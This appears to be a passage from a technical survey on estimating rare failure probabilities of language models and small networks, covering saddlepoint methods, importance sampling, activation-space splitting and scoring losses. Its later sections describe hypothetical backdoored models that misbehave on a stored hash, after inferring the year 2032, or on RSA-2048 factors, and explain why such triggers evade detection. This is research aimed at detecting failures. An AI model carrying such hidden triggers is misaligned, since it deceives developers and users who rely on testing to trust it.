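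1. At the saddlepoint, D = θK'(θ) − K(θ) is the rate function K*(a), as shown earlier.
2. Estimating K there takes about exp(K*(a)) draws, which is one divided by the Chernoff bound.
3. For a sum of many independent terms, Cramér's theorem gives p the exponential order exp(−K*(a)), so direct sampling, which needs some multiple of 1/p draws, has a cost of the same exponential order.

Someone who estimates K from plain draws of the whole score has thus paid for the failure count already.

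The theorem has conditions. Chatterjee and Diaconis assume that the average of exp(θ'|S|) is finite for some θ' larger than θ. They also use the standard deviation of the log-weight over tilted draws, σ = θ√K''(θ), to say how sharp the threshold is. For any positive r, exp(D + rσ) draws bring the average relative error below

exp(−rσ/4) + 4/r.

With only exp(D − rσ) draws, the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most

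exp(−rσ/2) + 4/((1 − δ)r²).

If σ is small compared with D, these two statements determine the required sample size closely on a logarithmic scale. For independent terms, D grows like m and σ like √m, so the threshold becomes sharper relative to D as terms are added. The toy example has only ten terms, with D = 9.0 and σ = 6.3, and the range within one σ of D corresponds to sample sizes from 15 to 4.6 million draws.

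An exact calculation puts the required sample size within that range but far above exp(D), which is 8,200 draws here. Sums above 26 contribute 63% of the average of exp(2S/3), and 8,200 draws contain about one such sum. To bring the unseen share down to 10%, the sample would have to reach sums of about 43, which occur once in two billion draws. Failures occur once in 140,000 draws, and direct sampling can estimate their rate p to within 10% from 14 million draws, so at this tilt K is harder to estimate from whole sums than p is.

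This is because K at the saddlepoint depends on scores spread widely around a, including many well beyond it, whereas p depends mostly on scores just past a. An analyst can avoid needing so many samples by sampling through a series of intermediate tilts, but those samples are no longer ordinary draws.

### What independence buys

The argument above doesn't use the fact that the toy sum's ten terms are independent and have the same distribution. K is therefore ten times K₁, the cumulant generating function of one term. The exponent of 9.0 splits into 0.9 per term, and exp(0.9) is about 2.5. Single terms often reach the values that matter, so an analyst can estimate K₁ from them and multiply by ten.

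One thousand conversations give 1,000 sums but 10,000 terms, the largest of which is typically between 9 and 10. Ten terms redrawn from this collection can therefore sum to more than 90, and the saddlepoint equation for one term, K̂₁'(θ) = 3, has a solution.

The convergence rate follows from the exponential distribution. A term exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ, so the largest of N observed terms is around log N. After tilting by 2/3, the distribution is exponential with mean 3, so terms above x contribute a share e^(−x/3) of the average of exp(2X/3). Setting x = log N gives a share of N^(−1/3) from terms larger than those in the sample, and the typical error is about this size.

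That error compounds because K̂ = 10K̂₁. If the estimate of E[exp(θX)] is 10% too low, the factor exp(K) in the tail estimate is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 times its correct value. With 10,000 terms the unseen share is about 5%, which compounds to an error of a factor of 1.6. Getting exp(K) within about 10% takes a million terms, or 100,000 sums. This is 140 times fewer than direct sampling needs, and the advantage grows quickly with m. Estimating the probability for 100 terms and a threshold of 300, which is about 10⁻⁴¹, would by the same reasoning take a billion terms, or ten million sums.

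According to Rohwer and colleagues, when the error in K̂₁ shrinks like 1/√N, N must grow like m² to keep the relative error of the tail estimate constant, because the error in K̂₁ is multiplied by m. Direct sampling needs a number of draws that grows exponentially in m. In the toy example, N grows like m³ because the error shrinks more slowly. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) explains the gain over direct sampling by finding that, for sums of light-tailed terms, the data typically have to reach only as far into each term's tail as the logarithm of the number of terms. Heavy-tailed terms lack this property.

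### Error bars that mean nothing

The second difficulty in the toy example is that exp(θX) has infinite variance at the saddlepoint. The variance depends on the mean of exp(2θX), which is finite only for 2θ < 1, and at the saddlepoint 2θ is 4/3. Software will still print a standard error, because any sample has a finite standard deviation, but that standard error does not describe how far K̂ is likely to be from K.

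Rohwer and colleagues divide the tilts into three ranges. Up to half of a critical value θ_c, the average of exp(θS) has approximately normal errors and the usual error bars work. Between θ_c/2 and θ_c it still converges, but its errors have a heavy tail. They recommend splitting the data into several samples, estimating K in each and using the spread. Above θ_c the estimate does not converge, and no error bar can rescue it. How fast θ_c grows with the sample depends on the score's upper tail:

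| Upper tail of the score | Critical tilt θ_c |
|---|---|
| Power law | 0 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 1, however large n is |
| Normal | grows like √(log n) |
| Bounded, density falling linearly to zero | grows like √n |
| 0 or 1, or uniform | no limit |

Their exponential test case matches one term of the toy sum. Across 200 repeated samples of 1,000 values each, the estimated rate function agreed with the exact one up to a mean of 2, which corresponds to θ = ½. Beyond that, its error bars were very large. A mean of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 20 in the toy sum. A threshold of 30 lies in the middle range, where estimates converge but the usual error bars are not valid.

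An estimate can be usable even if its variance is infinite. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case in which the mean squared error is infinite but the KL divergence is finite. The exp(D) result still holds in that case because averaging the logarithms of the weights reduces the influence of rare, very large weights.

The last row of the table is reassuring only once the sample includes a value at the top of the range. Rohwer and colleagues estimated K well from 20 draws of a variable that equals 1 with probability 0.4, but 20 verdicts from a judge that flags one output in 100,000 would almost certainly all be 0.

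### Empirical saddlepoint methods

Statisticians have put K̂ into the saddlepoint formula since the 1980s, at first to approximate bootstrap results. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a statistic, such as a mean, by redrawing from the data many times with replacement and recomputing the statistic each time. For a sum of redrawn terms, K̂₁ is the exact cumulant generating function of each term. Davison and Hinkley (1988), in *Saddlepoint Approximations in Resampling Methods*, used the formula in place of the redrawing and found it accurate in several simple applications. Wang (1990), in *Saddlepoint Approximations in Resampling Analysis*, showed that its relative errors for a resampled mean shrink at the same rate as when the distribution is known.

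Both results concern the distribution of resampled data. Resampling never produces a term larger than the largest one observed, so this distribution can have the wrong tail even when the formula reproduces it almost perfectly. An estimate of the real failure rate therefore includes the error of K̂ as well as the error of the formula.

According to *An Extended Empirical Saddlepoint Approximation for Intractable Likelihoods* (Fasiolo, Wood and colleagues, 2016), Feuerverger's 1989 study of the error of K̂ showed that the empirical saddlepoint density approaches the one based on the true K at the usual rate of 1/√n if K is finite at 2θ, and more slowly if it is not. The variance in the toy example becomes infinite at this same boundary.

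Fasiolo and colleagues also deal with the missing solution. They blend K̂ with the K of a normal distribution fitted to the data, giving the normal more weight the further the point lies from the mean. The saddlepoint equation then has a solution everywhere. They wanted the method for fitting ecological models. If a candidate model never produces anything like the observed data, the method only has to give it a low probability instead of an undefined one. Estimating failure rates requires that low probability to be accurate, but far from the data it comes from the fitted normal.

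### A mode the sample has missed

The chatbot with two modes illustrates how serious this problem can be. Its harm score is standard normal except in one conversation in a million, when the mean is 8. Suppose the threshold is again 6, and the developer doesn't know K and has only 100,000 scored conversations.

With probability 90%, none of the samples comes from the rare mode. The largest score is then about 4.4, so K̂'(θ) = 6 has no solution. Extrapolating from a fitted normal curve gives 10⁻⁹, about a thousandth of the true rate of 9.8 × 10⁻⁷, although the method seems reasonable because the sampled scores are normally distributed.

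The usual checks do not reveal the error. At θ = 1.743, the true saddlepoint for this threshold, K is 2.28. The sample gives 1.52 with a standard error of 0.014, so the estimate is more than fifty standard errors too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest draw's share of the total weight, and mention 1% as a possible limit. Here the share is about 0.5%, below that limit. Their diagnostic is the average share over many repeated samples. That average would expose the rare mode, but only because the repetitions together contain millions of draws.

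The KL divergence also gives too small a sample size here. It equals 8.2, which corresponds to about 3,600 draws, but the log-weights do not cluster around that value. They average 0.8 in the 47% of tilted draws that come from the ordinary mode and 14.7 in the 53% that come from the rare mode. The condition of Beh and colleagues gives the right sample size because it requires the weight of a typical tilted draw to be small compared with n. More than half of tilted draws have weights around e^14.7, so n must be well above 2.4 million. A sample that large would contain a couple of failures that could be counted directly.

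Duffy and Williamson prove that the probability of a given mistake in the estimated rate function falls exponentially with the sample size, for any distribution of the terms. The speed of the fall is the KL divergence of the distribution the sample appears to come from relative to the true one. This guarantee is weak for the chatbot, because a standard normal differs from its true score distribution by a divergence of only about one in a million. The probability of being misled therefore falls like exp(−n/10⁶), which is still about 90% at n = 100,000.

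### Dependence between tokens

An answer's score is often a sum over its tokens, but the tokens are not independent, so K cannot be estimated one token at a time.

The Gärtner–Ellis theorem extends Cramér's result to this case. Let S be the score of an answer with m tokens, and define the scaled cumulant generating function

λ(θ) = lim (1/m) log E[exp(θS)] as m → ∞.

If this limit exists and is differentiable for every θ, then for x above the long-run mean, the probability that S reaches mx has exponential order exp(−mλ*(x)), where λ*(x) is the largest value of θx − λ(θ) over θ. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) gives this version. More general versions allow λ to be infinite for some θ, but require its slope to grow without limit as θ approaches the edge of the finite range. *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* notes that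 this extra condition is generally needed for dependent terms but not for independent ones.

So a rate function can exist without independence. Burenev, Cloete and colleagues (2025), in *An introduction to large deviations with applications in physics*, give averages over a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, as a standard example. But dependence can greatly change the exponent. Suppose that a judge flags 10% of tokens in the long run, and consider answers in which at least half of the tokens are flagged. If the tokens are independent, the exponent is 0.511 per token. If flagged tokens instead cluster, with a 55% chance of a flag after a flagged token and 5% after any other, the long-run share is still 10%, but the exponent falls to 0.136. This is calculated from λ(θ), which for a Markov chain is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the transition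 matrix after multiplying each probability of moving to a flagged token by e^θ.

In a 100-token answer, the exponential order is 10⁻²² in the independent case and 10⁻⁶ in the clustered case. In the clustered case, a developer who pooled all the tokens, estimated K₁ perfectly and multiplied it by 100 would wrongly report 10⁻²².

Rohwer and colleagues describe a remedy called block averaging. The analyst groups consecutive terms into blocks of length b, adds up the scores within each block, and treats the block totals as independent. The totals are nearly independent if b is well above the distance over which terms influence each other. In practice, the analyst lengthens the blocks until the estimate stops changing. In the clustered example, the correlation between two tokens halves with each additional step between them, so blocks of about ten would be reasonable, each with an exponent of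 about 1.4.

However, each block has to be sampled as a whole, and its exponent grows with its length. If the opening words determine whether an answer refuses or complies, that choice affects every later token, so the entire answer has to be treated as one block. Rohwer and colleagues conclude that for a quantity with no additive structure, estimating the generating function offers no real gain over direct sampling.

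### When the tilted distribution splits in two

A refusal that is settled at the start also breaks the differentiability condition. Suppose that each token of a refusing answer adds a standard normal amount to the score, while each token of a complying answer adds a normal amount with mean 1 and variance 1. Let a fraction e^(−cm) of answers comply, for some c between 0 and ½. Then

E[exp(θS)] = (1 − e^(−cm)) exp(mθ²/2) + e^(−cm) exp(m(θ + θ²/2)).

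For large m, the larger of the two terms dominates the logarithm, so λ(θ) is the larger of θ²/2 and θ + θ²/2 − c. The two curves cross at θ = c, and nearly all tilted answers are refusals below this tilt and compliant above it. The slope of λ jumps from c to c + 1 at θ = c, so no tilt has a typical score per token between those values, although the thresholds of interest may well lie in that range.

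For a finite m, the jump becomes a steep but smooth rise, so a saddlepoint exists for every threshold. When the threshold lies in the gap, the tilted distribution at its saddlepoint has two clusters, one on each side of the threshold, with empty space between them. The two-mode chatbot is the case m = 64 and c = 0.216, with the total score divided by 8. Its threshold of 6 corresponds to 0.75 per token, which is inside the gap from 0.216 to 1.216.

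In the gap, the transform λ* replaces the true rate function with a straight line. At 0.75 the line gives an exponent of 0.139 per token, but the true exponent for reaching the threshold is 0.216, since the most likely way to get there is to comply. *Large deviations for correlated random variables described by a matrix product ansatz* (2013) treats a kink in λ as a sign that the true rate function either is not convex or contains a straight segment, and λ alone does not determine which. Physicists call such a kink a first-order phase transition. Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem has a version for large systems, in which the required number of draws has a sharp exponential threshold. That version excludes tilts at which a first-order phase transition occurs.

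If the fraction of complying answers does not shrink with length, c is zero and the kink is at θ = 0. The exponent is then zero for every threshold below 1 per token. The failure rate is the fraction of answers that comply, and λ contains no information about that fraction, so the developer still has to estimate a single small probability.

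## Does it help to tilt a simplified model of the network?

Estimating K takes little compute when the score is a sum of independent terms, but a network's score is not such a sum. A sampler can instead tilt on a surrogate, a simpler function whose K has a formula, and then run the real network on every draw to see whether it fails. Wu and Hilton built a method of this kind and compared it with three others on small language models.

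### A surrogate with a known K

Their inputs, as described at the start, consist of independent tokens, and an input fails if a chosen target token gets the largest logit. Let Pᵢ(v) be the probability of token v at position i, and suppose we approximate the target's logit by a sum with one score for each of the m positions:

S̃(x) = s₁(x₁) + … + s_m(x_m).

The terms are independent, so the K of the surrogate is a sum that a computer can evaluate exactly:

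K̃(θ) = Σᵢ log Σᵥ Pᵢ(v) exp(θsᵢ(v)).

Tilting by S̃ changes each position separately. The new probability of token v at position i is proportional to Pᵢ(v) exp(θsᵢ(v)), so drawing a tilted input is as easy as drawing an untilted one. The importance weight is exp(K̃(θ) − θS̃(x)), and the estimate of p is the average weight over all draws, with the weight set to zero when the real network doesn't output the target token. This doesn't work for ordinary prompts, because their tokens depend on one another.

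An invented example with a perfect surrogate gives a baseline for judging wrong ones. Each input has 20 tokens, and each token has a 1% chance of being one of ten equally common trigger words. The network fails when an input contains at least five trigger words, so the failure rate is 1.37 × 10⁻⁶. A perfect surrogate scores every trigger word 1 and every other word 0. Its saddlepoint is θ = log 33 ≈ 3.5, which raises the share of trigger words from 1% to 25%. About 370 draws then estimate the failure rate to within 10%, compared with 73 million for direct sampling.

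Now suppose that the surrogate gives a score of 1 to only five of the ten trigger words. The failure rate computed from the surrogate alone would be 4.6 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times too low, and more computing would not improve it. Sampling at the same θ and checking each draw with the real network still gives an unbiased estimate, but the relative variance is about 510,000 per draw, not much below the 730,000 of direct sampling. The sampler almost never draws failures made up largely of the five omitted words, and these account for most of the variance. Even so, a run of 65,536 draws typically gives an estimate within about a factor of two of p, whereas direct sampling with that many draws finds no failure 91% of the time.

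### Getting the scores from gradients

Wu and Hilton take the scores sᵢ(v) from the network's gradient. For a given input, the gradient approximates how much the target's logit would change if token v replaced the token at position i. They average this over many inputs and call the method Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS). The average should cover the inputs that matter, which are tilted ones, but tilting requires the scores. They resolve this by alternating between the two:

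1. Draw 256 inputs from the current proposal, which at the start is the original distribution.
2. Compute an estimate of p from these inputs and their weights.
3. Average the gradients over the same inputs, and combine them with those of earlier rounds, giving recent rounds more weight.
4. Tilt the original distribution by the new scores and return to step 1.

The final estimate is the average of the estimates from all 256 rounds. It is unbiased because each round's proposal depends only on earlier rounds.

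Wu and Hilton write the tilt θ as 1/T, where T is a temperature. They tried nine temperatures between 0.2 and 5 on 100 tokens that were more common than the targets, with rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and kept the one that gave the lowest error, rather than solving a saddlepoint equation. For each combination of model and input distribution, they used one temperature for all the target tokens, although the tokens' rates differ by up to a factor of 10,000. A saddlepoint equation, K̃'(θ) = a, would give each token its own θ, but it needs a fixed threshold a. The target's logit has no fixed threshold because it must exceed the largest of the other logits, which varies from input to input. Wu and Hilton expect that more careful tuning would moderately improve the results.

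A sum of per-token scores can't represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton mention a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. If all tokens are equally common, every token at either position has the same average effect on the logit. The scores are then all equal, so tilting reduces to direct sampling.

### Three other methods

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) avoids this problem by tilting on the target's true logit. No one can write down the resulting distribution, but a random walk can sample from it. Each step picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change. The acceptance rule makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to their tilted probabilities. It uses only ratios of these probabilities, so K cancels out.

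The importance weights do require K. Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same draws, which makes the estimator self-normalised, and they report that most of the error comes from other steps. The formula in their text gives the correct importance weight, but the last line of their printed pseudocode gives its reciprocal.

The other two methods don't search for a failing input. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is the normal fit to the logit gap described at the start, which keeps only the first two cumulants of K.

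Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the network's final activation, the 512 numbers from which these models compute all their logits. It records the activations for n ordinary inputs and rescales them so that the coordinates are uncorrelated (whitening). It then splits each activation into its component along one chosen direction and the remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder gives n² artificial activations, and the estimate is the share of them for which the target has the largest logit. With n = 65,536, there are about 4.3 billion pairs, but sorting the components avoids having to check each one.

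Recombination helps most when a failure needs a similar contribution from both parts. A failure with probability p then takes about 1/√p inputs, or 32,000 for a rate of 10⁻⁹. If the failure depends on only one part, recombination does no better than direct sampling. Wu and Hilton therefore choose the direction of the shortest rescaled activation that gives the target the highest score. If activations were normally distributed, that activation would be the most likely failure, called the dominating point of the failure region.

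The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent, when they are only uncorrelated. With far more inputs than the budget allowed, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, still below that of the sampling methods. More data would have removed sampling noise, so the remaining error must come from the independence assumption. According to *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), the method began as an attempt to model the logits as normally distributed. That model did not capture the tails, but splitting the activations in two proved useful on its own.

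### Results on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, including hexadecimal characters, English words, Spanish text fragments and Python code. For nearly every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens, using the range of rates and the budget of about 65,000 model calls given earlier. They developed the methods on four of the distributions and got similar results when they tested the finished versions on the other four.

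The table converts their average squared error in log p into a typical factor by which an estimate was wrong. The first row shows the error from using the same best-fitting estimate for every token.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal fit (GLD) | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Recombined activations (QLD) | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Gradient surrogate (ITGIS) | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
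| Tilt by the true logit (MHIS) | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Tilting the simplified model was the best method for the one-layer network, but it was clearly worse than tilting by the true logit for the four-layer one. Wu and Hilton say this is because larger models are harder to approximate with linear functions and depend more on interactions between tokens.

The tuned temperatures support this. For hexadecimal inputs, the best temperature for the gradient method was 1 with one layer and 5, the highest value tested, with four. A temperature of 5 corresponds to θ = 0.2, a much weaker tilt, so the surrogate had become so inaccurate that it was better to rely on it less. The same happened with prompts that ask the model to continue a pattern, such as "A for American R for Return". In both cases, the four-layer error was close to that of the constant.

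But the order of the methods varies by distribution. On Spanish fragments, the gradient method beat the Metropolis–Hastings walk at all three sizes, and even the recombination method beat it with four layers. A developer could not have predicted this from the number of layers alone.

All these figures make the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the raw estimates. They replaced each estimate x with axᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method, model and input distribution to minimise the error against the true rates. This corrects consistent bias and turns estimates of zero into a sensible small number. To guard against overfitting, they tested each token on a fit made without it. A developer who doesn't know any true rates can't make this adjustment.

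The comparison may understate what sampling can do. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) summary of the work, says that more advanced sampling methods might have done better. The team didn't implement them because it was more interested in methods that need no failing examples. In his critique *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), former ARC researcher David Matolcsi describes the experiment as a negative result for ARC's own approach.

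### Splitting in activation space

Parulekar and Liu ran the same benchmark without adjusting the estimates. For the rarest tokens, both sampling methods often found no failing input and returned an estimate of exactly zero. Their alternative, GA-AMLS, searches among activations instead of inputs. Activations vary continuously, which makes them easier to search than text.

The method uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which replaces one very rare event with a series of common ones. The score is the target's margin over the other logits, so failure means reaching 0. The procedure is as follows:

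1. Fit a probability distribution to the whitened activations of 65,536 ordinary inputs, and start with 2,000 of these activations.
2. Set a level that 40% of them reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that follows the fitted distribution but never goes below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0, then multiply the surviving fractions together.

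At 40% per level, estimating a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 levels. The method doesn't require a tilt, importance weights or K.

The fitted distribution that worked best treats the whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables, each with a density that falls like 1/u⁶ at large values u. With such power-law tails, K is infinite, so exponential tilting is impossible for these coordinates. The logit gap still has a finite K because the network rescales each activation to a limited length before computing the logits.

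Replacing the Student-t distribution with a normal one raised the loss during tuning by a median factor of about five. To see why, Parulekar and Liu took 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions in the two-layer model and counted how many had estimates at least 1,000 times too low. For hexadecimal inputs, the count was 11 with the normal distribution, 6 with moderately heavy tails, 1 with the default setting and 0 with heavier tails than the default. The choice made little difference for English words and Python code. The test is small, but the effect on hexadecimal inputs is too large to be due to chance.

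The gradient method draws real inputs and uses importance weights to correct for its simplified model. GA-AMLS instead estimates the failure rate under its fitted activation distribution, so any mismatch with the real distribution biases the result. The activations it finds may not correspond to any possible input.

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal this bias, because five runs can agree closely and all be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 tokens, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. The random walks also seemed to mix well, which suggests that the fitted distribution is the main source of error.

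The method also took 300 to 400 times as long per estimate as recombination and 3 to 7 times as long as the two sampling methods, so the comparison does not give the methods equal computing time.

### How to score an estimate of a tiny probability

Ordinary squared error is not useful for comparing these methods because an estimate of zero does too well. If the true rate p is 10⁻⁷, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁴. Zero has a lower expected squared error than direct sampling with n samples whenever p is below about 1/n. This is a problem for the research goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), which is to produce estimates from a network's structure that match the squared error of direct sampling. For the failure rates that matter here, always answering zero would meet the numerical part of that standard.

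Wu and Hilton mainly use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate p̂:

loss = p/p̂ − log(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which is why the adjustment was necessary.

The Itakura–Saito loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that an estimator minimises its expected loss by reporting the expected value of p, which a developer needs to work out how many failures to expect. Squared error in log p lacks this property. If the evidence leaves p equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best report under the Itakura–Saito loss is 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the best report under squared error in log p is 10⁻⁷.

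Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero:

loss = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to p̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite, and α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates. If ε is zero, α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, the loss penalizes underestimating and overestimating by the same factor equally. To compare tokens of different rarity, they multiply each loss by p^(α−2), which makes it depend almost entirely on the ratio of p̂ to p.

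The choice of α changes the ranking. These are the average losses across the eight input distributions:

| Loss and model | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, 1 layer | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, 2 layers | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, 4 layers | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, 1 layer | 84,000 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2, 2 layers | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,000 | 20,500 |
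| α = 2, 4 layers | 538,000 | 279,000 | 860 | 4,500 |

With equal penalties, splitting does best, though it is nearly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, recombination does best because its estimates tend to be too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Its averages of 2,000 and 860 show that it sometimes underestimates badly, so a developer can't treat its output as an upper limit.

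The two sampling methods ranked highest in Wu and Hilton's comparison but rank lowest here, mainly because of how estimates of zero are penalized. For a token with a rate of 10⁻⁷, the penalty at α = 1.5 is about 330 for an estimate of zero but only 3 for an estimate off by a factor of ten. The averages therefore mostly reflect how often a method returned zero or something close to it. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for recombination, which improved its results.

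The adjusted comparison measures how much information the estimates contain, but it assumes that someone can calibrate them. The unadjusted comparison is closer to what a developer would face, although it penalises a sampler for reporting zero, even though a sensible user would take a zero to mean that the sampler had found nothing.

The advantage of splitting also depends on how rare the token is. For tokens with rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁷, recombination had the lower loss on the two- and four-layer models even with equal penalties. Splitting does better on the rarest tokens, but their reference rates are the least certain. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 or 50 times in the reference sample, splitting no longer beat recombination at every model size.

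### When failures are impossible to find

Sampling methods have to draw at least one failing input to give an estimate above zero. Wu and Hilton point out that this can be infeasible even when the failure rate is easy to work out. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. This standard cryptographic function turns any text into 256 bits that look random, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen output.

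The example separates the two classical methods neatly. Let the score be the number of ones among the 256 bits, and let failure mean at least 220 ones. If we treat the bits as fair coin tosses, the score is a sum of independent terms with

K(θ) = 256 log((1 + e^θ)/2).

The saddlepoint formula then gives a failure rate of about 10⁻³³ without running the model. Tilted importance sampling won't work, even though K is known, because there is no practical way to draw inputs whose hashes contain more ones than usual. Changing a single character of the input scrambles the whole hash, so neither a gradient nor a random walk would help find them.

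The argument proves that estimating a rate can be much easier than finding an example, but it is less clear that this helps with a trained model that contains a hidden trigger. The hash calculation works because nothing connects the definition of failure to the inputs people use. Suppose someone picks a phrase, stores its hash in a model, and makes the model misbehave whenever a prompt has that hash. Treating the hash as random gives a rate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But if one prompt in a million consists of exactly that phrase, the true rate is 10⁻⁶. The stored hash looks equally random whether the phrase is common or never used, so inspecting it doesn't reveal which is the case. Hashing a few million real prompts would, but that is direct sampling.

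Hilton accepts this limitation. He says it may be impossible to tell efficiently whether a model has a planted trigger, and that an estimator might need "advice" that identifies the trigger. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a post by an ARC researcher, says that analysing the finished weights is hopeless in the worst case if an adversary can scramble them so that they reveal nothing beyond the network's input-output behaviour. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record structure as it forms. This might work for a developer who trains the model, but not for someone who downloads the finished weights.

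A trigger that arises in ordinary training may be easier to detect than a cryptographic one. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write documents that trigger the misbehavior, but they might find separate parts of the network that check different details, such as the president's name. If the model misbehaves only when all the checks succeed, an estimator could combine their individual probabilities without needing a document that passes them all.

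Matolcsi doubts that this would give accurate rates. He considers a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, where each property occurs in 2 of every 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three rates gives 8 × 10⁻¹². But if the properties always occur together, the true rate is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The correlation depends on what people write, and the model's weights may contain no information about it.

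Even an accurate estimate can be too small to act on. Matolcsi recalls an example from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, of a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any test distribution that developers could construct today would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability. A perfect estimator would therefore give an equally small failure rate on that distribution, and training the model to reduce that rate would have almost no effect on the trigger. But once someone factors the number, the model will fail on every prompt that contains the factors.

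## Can the needed quantities be computed from the network's weights?

A network's weights fix its output for every input, so together with the input distribution they determine the failure rate. Two lines of research work from the weights instead of estimating K from samples. One searches a small network for all its failure regions and tilts the input distribution towards each one. The other computes approximate cumulants layer by layer without running the network on any input. Both assume normally distributed inputs.

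### Searching for every failure region

If the input X is a list of independent standard normal variables, its cumulant generating function is K(θ) = |θ|²/2, where θ is now a vector with one tilt per variable. Tilting by θ moves the mean of the inputs from zero to θ and changes nothing else about their distribution, but choosing θ is hard.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, solve this problem for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, and failure means that it reaches a threshold a. For standard normal inputs, their method is as follows:

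1. Find the failing input closest to the origin, b₁. This is the most likely failure.
2. Discard every input x with b₁·(x − b₁) ≥ 0, which is everything beyond the flat boundary through b₁ at right angles to the tilt.
3. Find the closest failing input among those left, discard the inputs beyond its boundary, and repeat until no failing input remains.
4. Draw inputs from an equal mixture of normal distributions centred on the points found, run the network on each draw, and weight the failures.

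The points b₁, …, b_r are the dominating points described earlier. For example, a network with two ReLUs can represent the two-sided failure from that discussion, Z ≥ 4 or Z ≤ −4.2, because ReLU(Z − 3) + ReLU(−Z − 3.2) is at least 1 in exactly those two cases. The first search finds 4, the second finds −4.2 and the third finds nothing. The method thus arrives at the mixture that needed only 550 draws, without needing the second region to be specified in advance.

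This works only if the search is exact, since a search that can overlook a failing input might stop too early. Bai and colleagues write each search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. For a ReLU whose input x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz, y ≤ x − l(1 − z), with z equal to 0 or 1.

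Setting z = 1 forces y = x, and z = 0 forces y = 0. All the constraints are linear, so a standard solver can find the closest failing input and prove that no other is closer.

The mixture also limits the importance weights. No failing input can have a weight above r·exp(−|b₁|²/2), so the relative variance per draw is at most r·exp(−|b₁|²/2)/p. Bai and colleagues prove that the relative variance grows no faster than a power of the threshold, while p shrinks exponentially. The sampler is therefore logarithmically efficient.

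### The network sizes reached

Each ReLU adds a variable that is 0 or 1, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of these variables. The largest network in the experiments had only two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, which allow 2²⁰⁰ on-off patterns in principle. As failures became rarer, the sampler's relative error roughly quadrupled, while the relative error of uniform sampling over the input square grew elevenfold.

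Bai and colleagues ran a more realistic test on a classifier of telescope images with ten inputs and two small hidden layers, with 20 neurons. They added normal noise to a correctly classified input and estimated the probability that the classification would change. The search found 217 dominating points, and 50,000 draws gave tight confidence intervals. That is a lot of points for such a small network, and larger networks may have many more. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023), a tutorial, lists three conditions under which dominating points are useful: the inputs have light tails, the points are easy to find, and there are not too many of them.

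Arief, Bai and colleagues later extended the method to systems too complicated to write as an integer program, in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021). They run the system on many inputs, train a small ReLU classifier to recognise the failures, and search the classifier for dominating points. Because the classifier can be wrong, they aim for an upper bound on p instead of an estimate. They fit the classifier so that its failure region contains the real one, which they can guarantee if raising any input variable never turns a failure into a success. A driving system might satisfy this condition when the input is how closely one car follows another, but there is no obvious way to order prompts so that a chatbot would.

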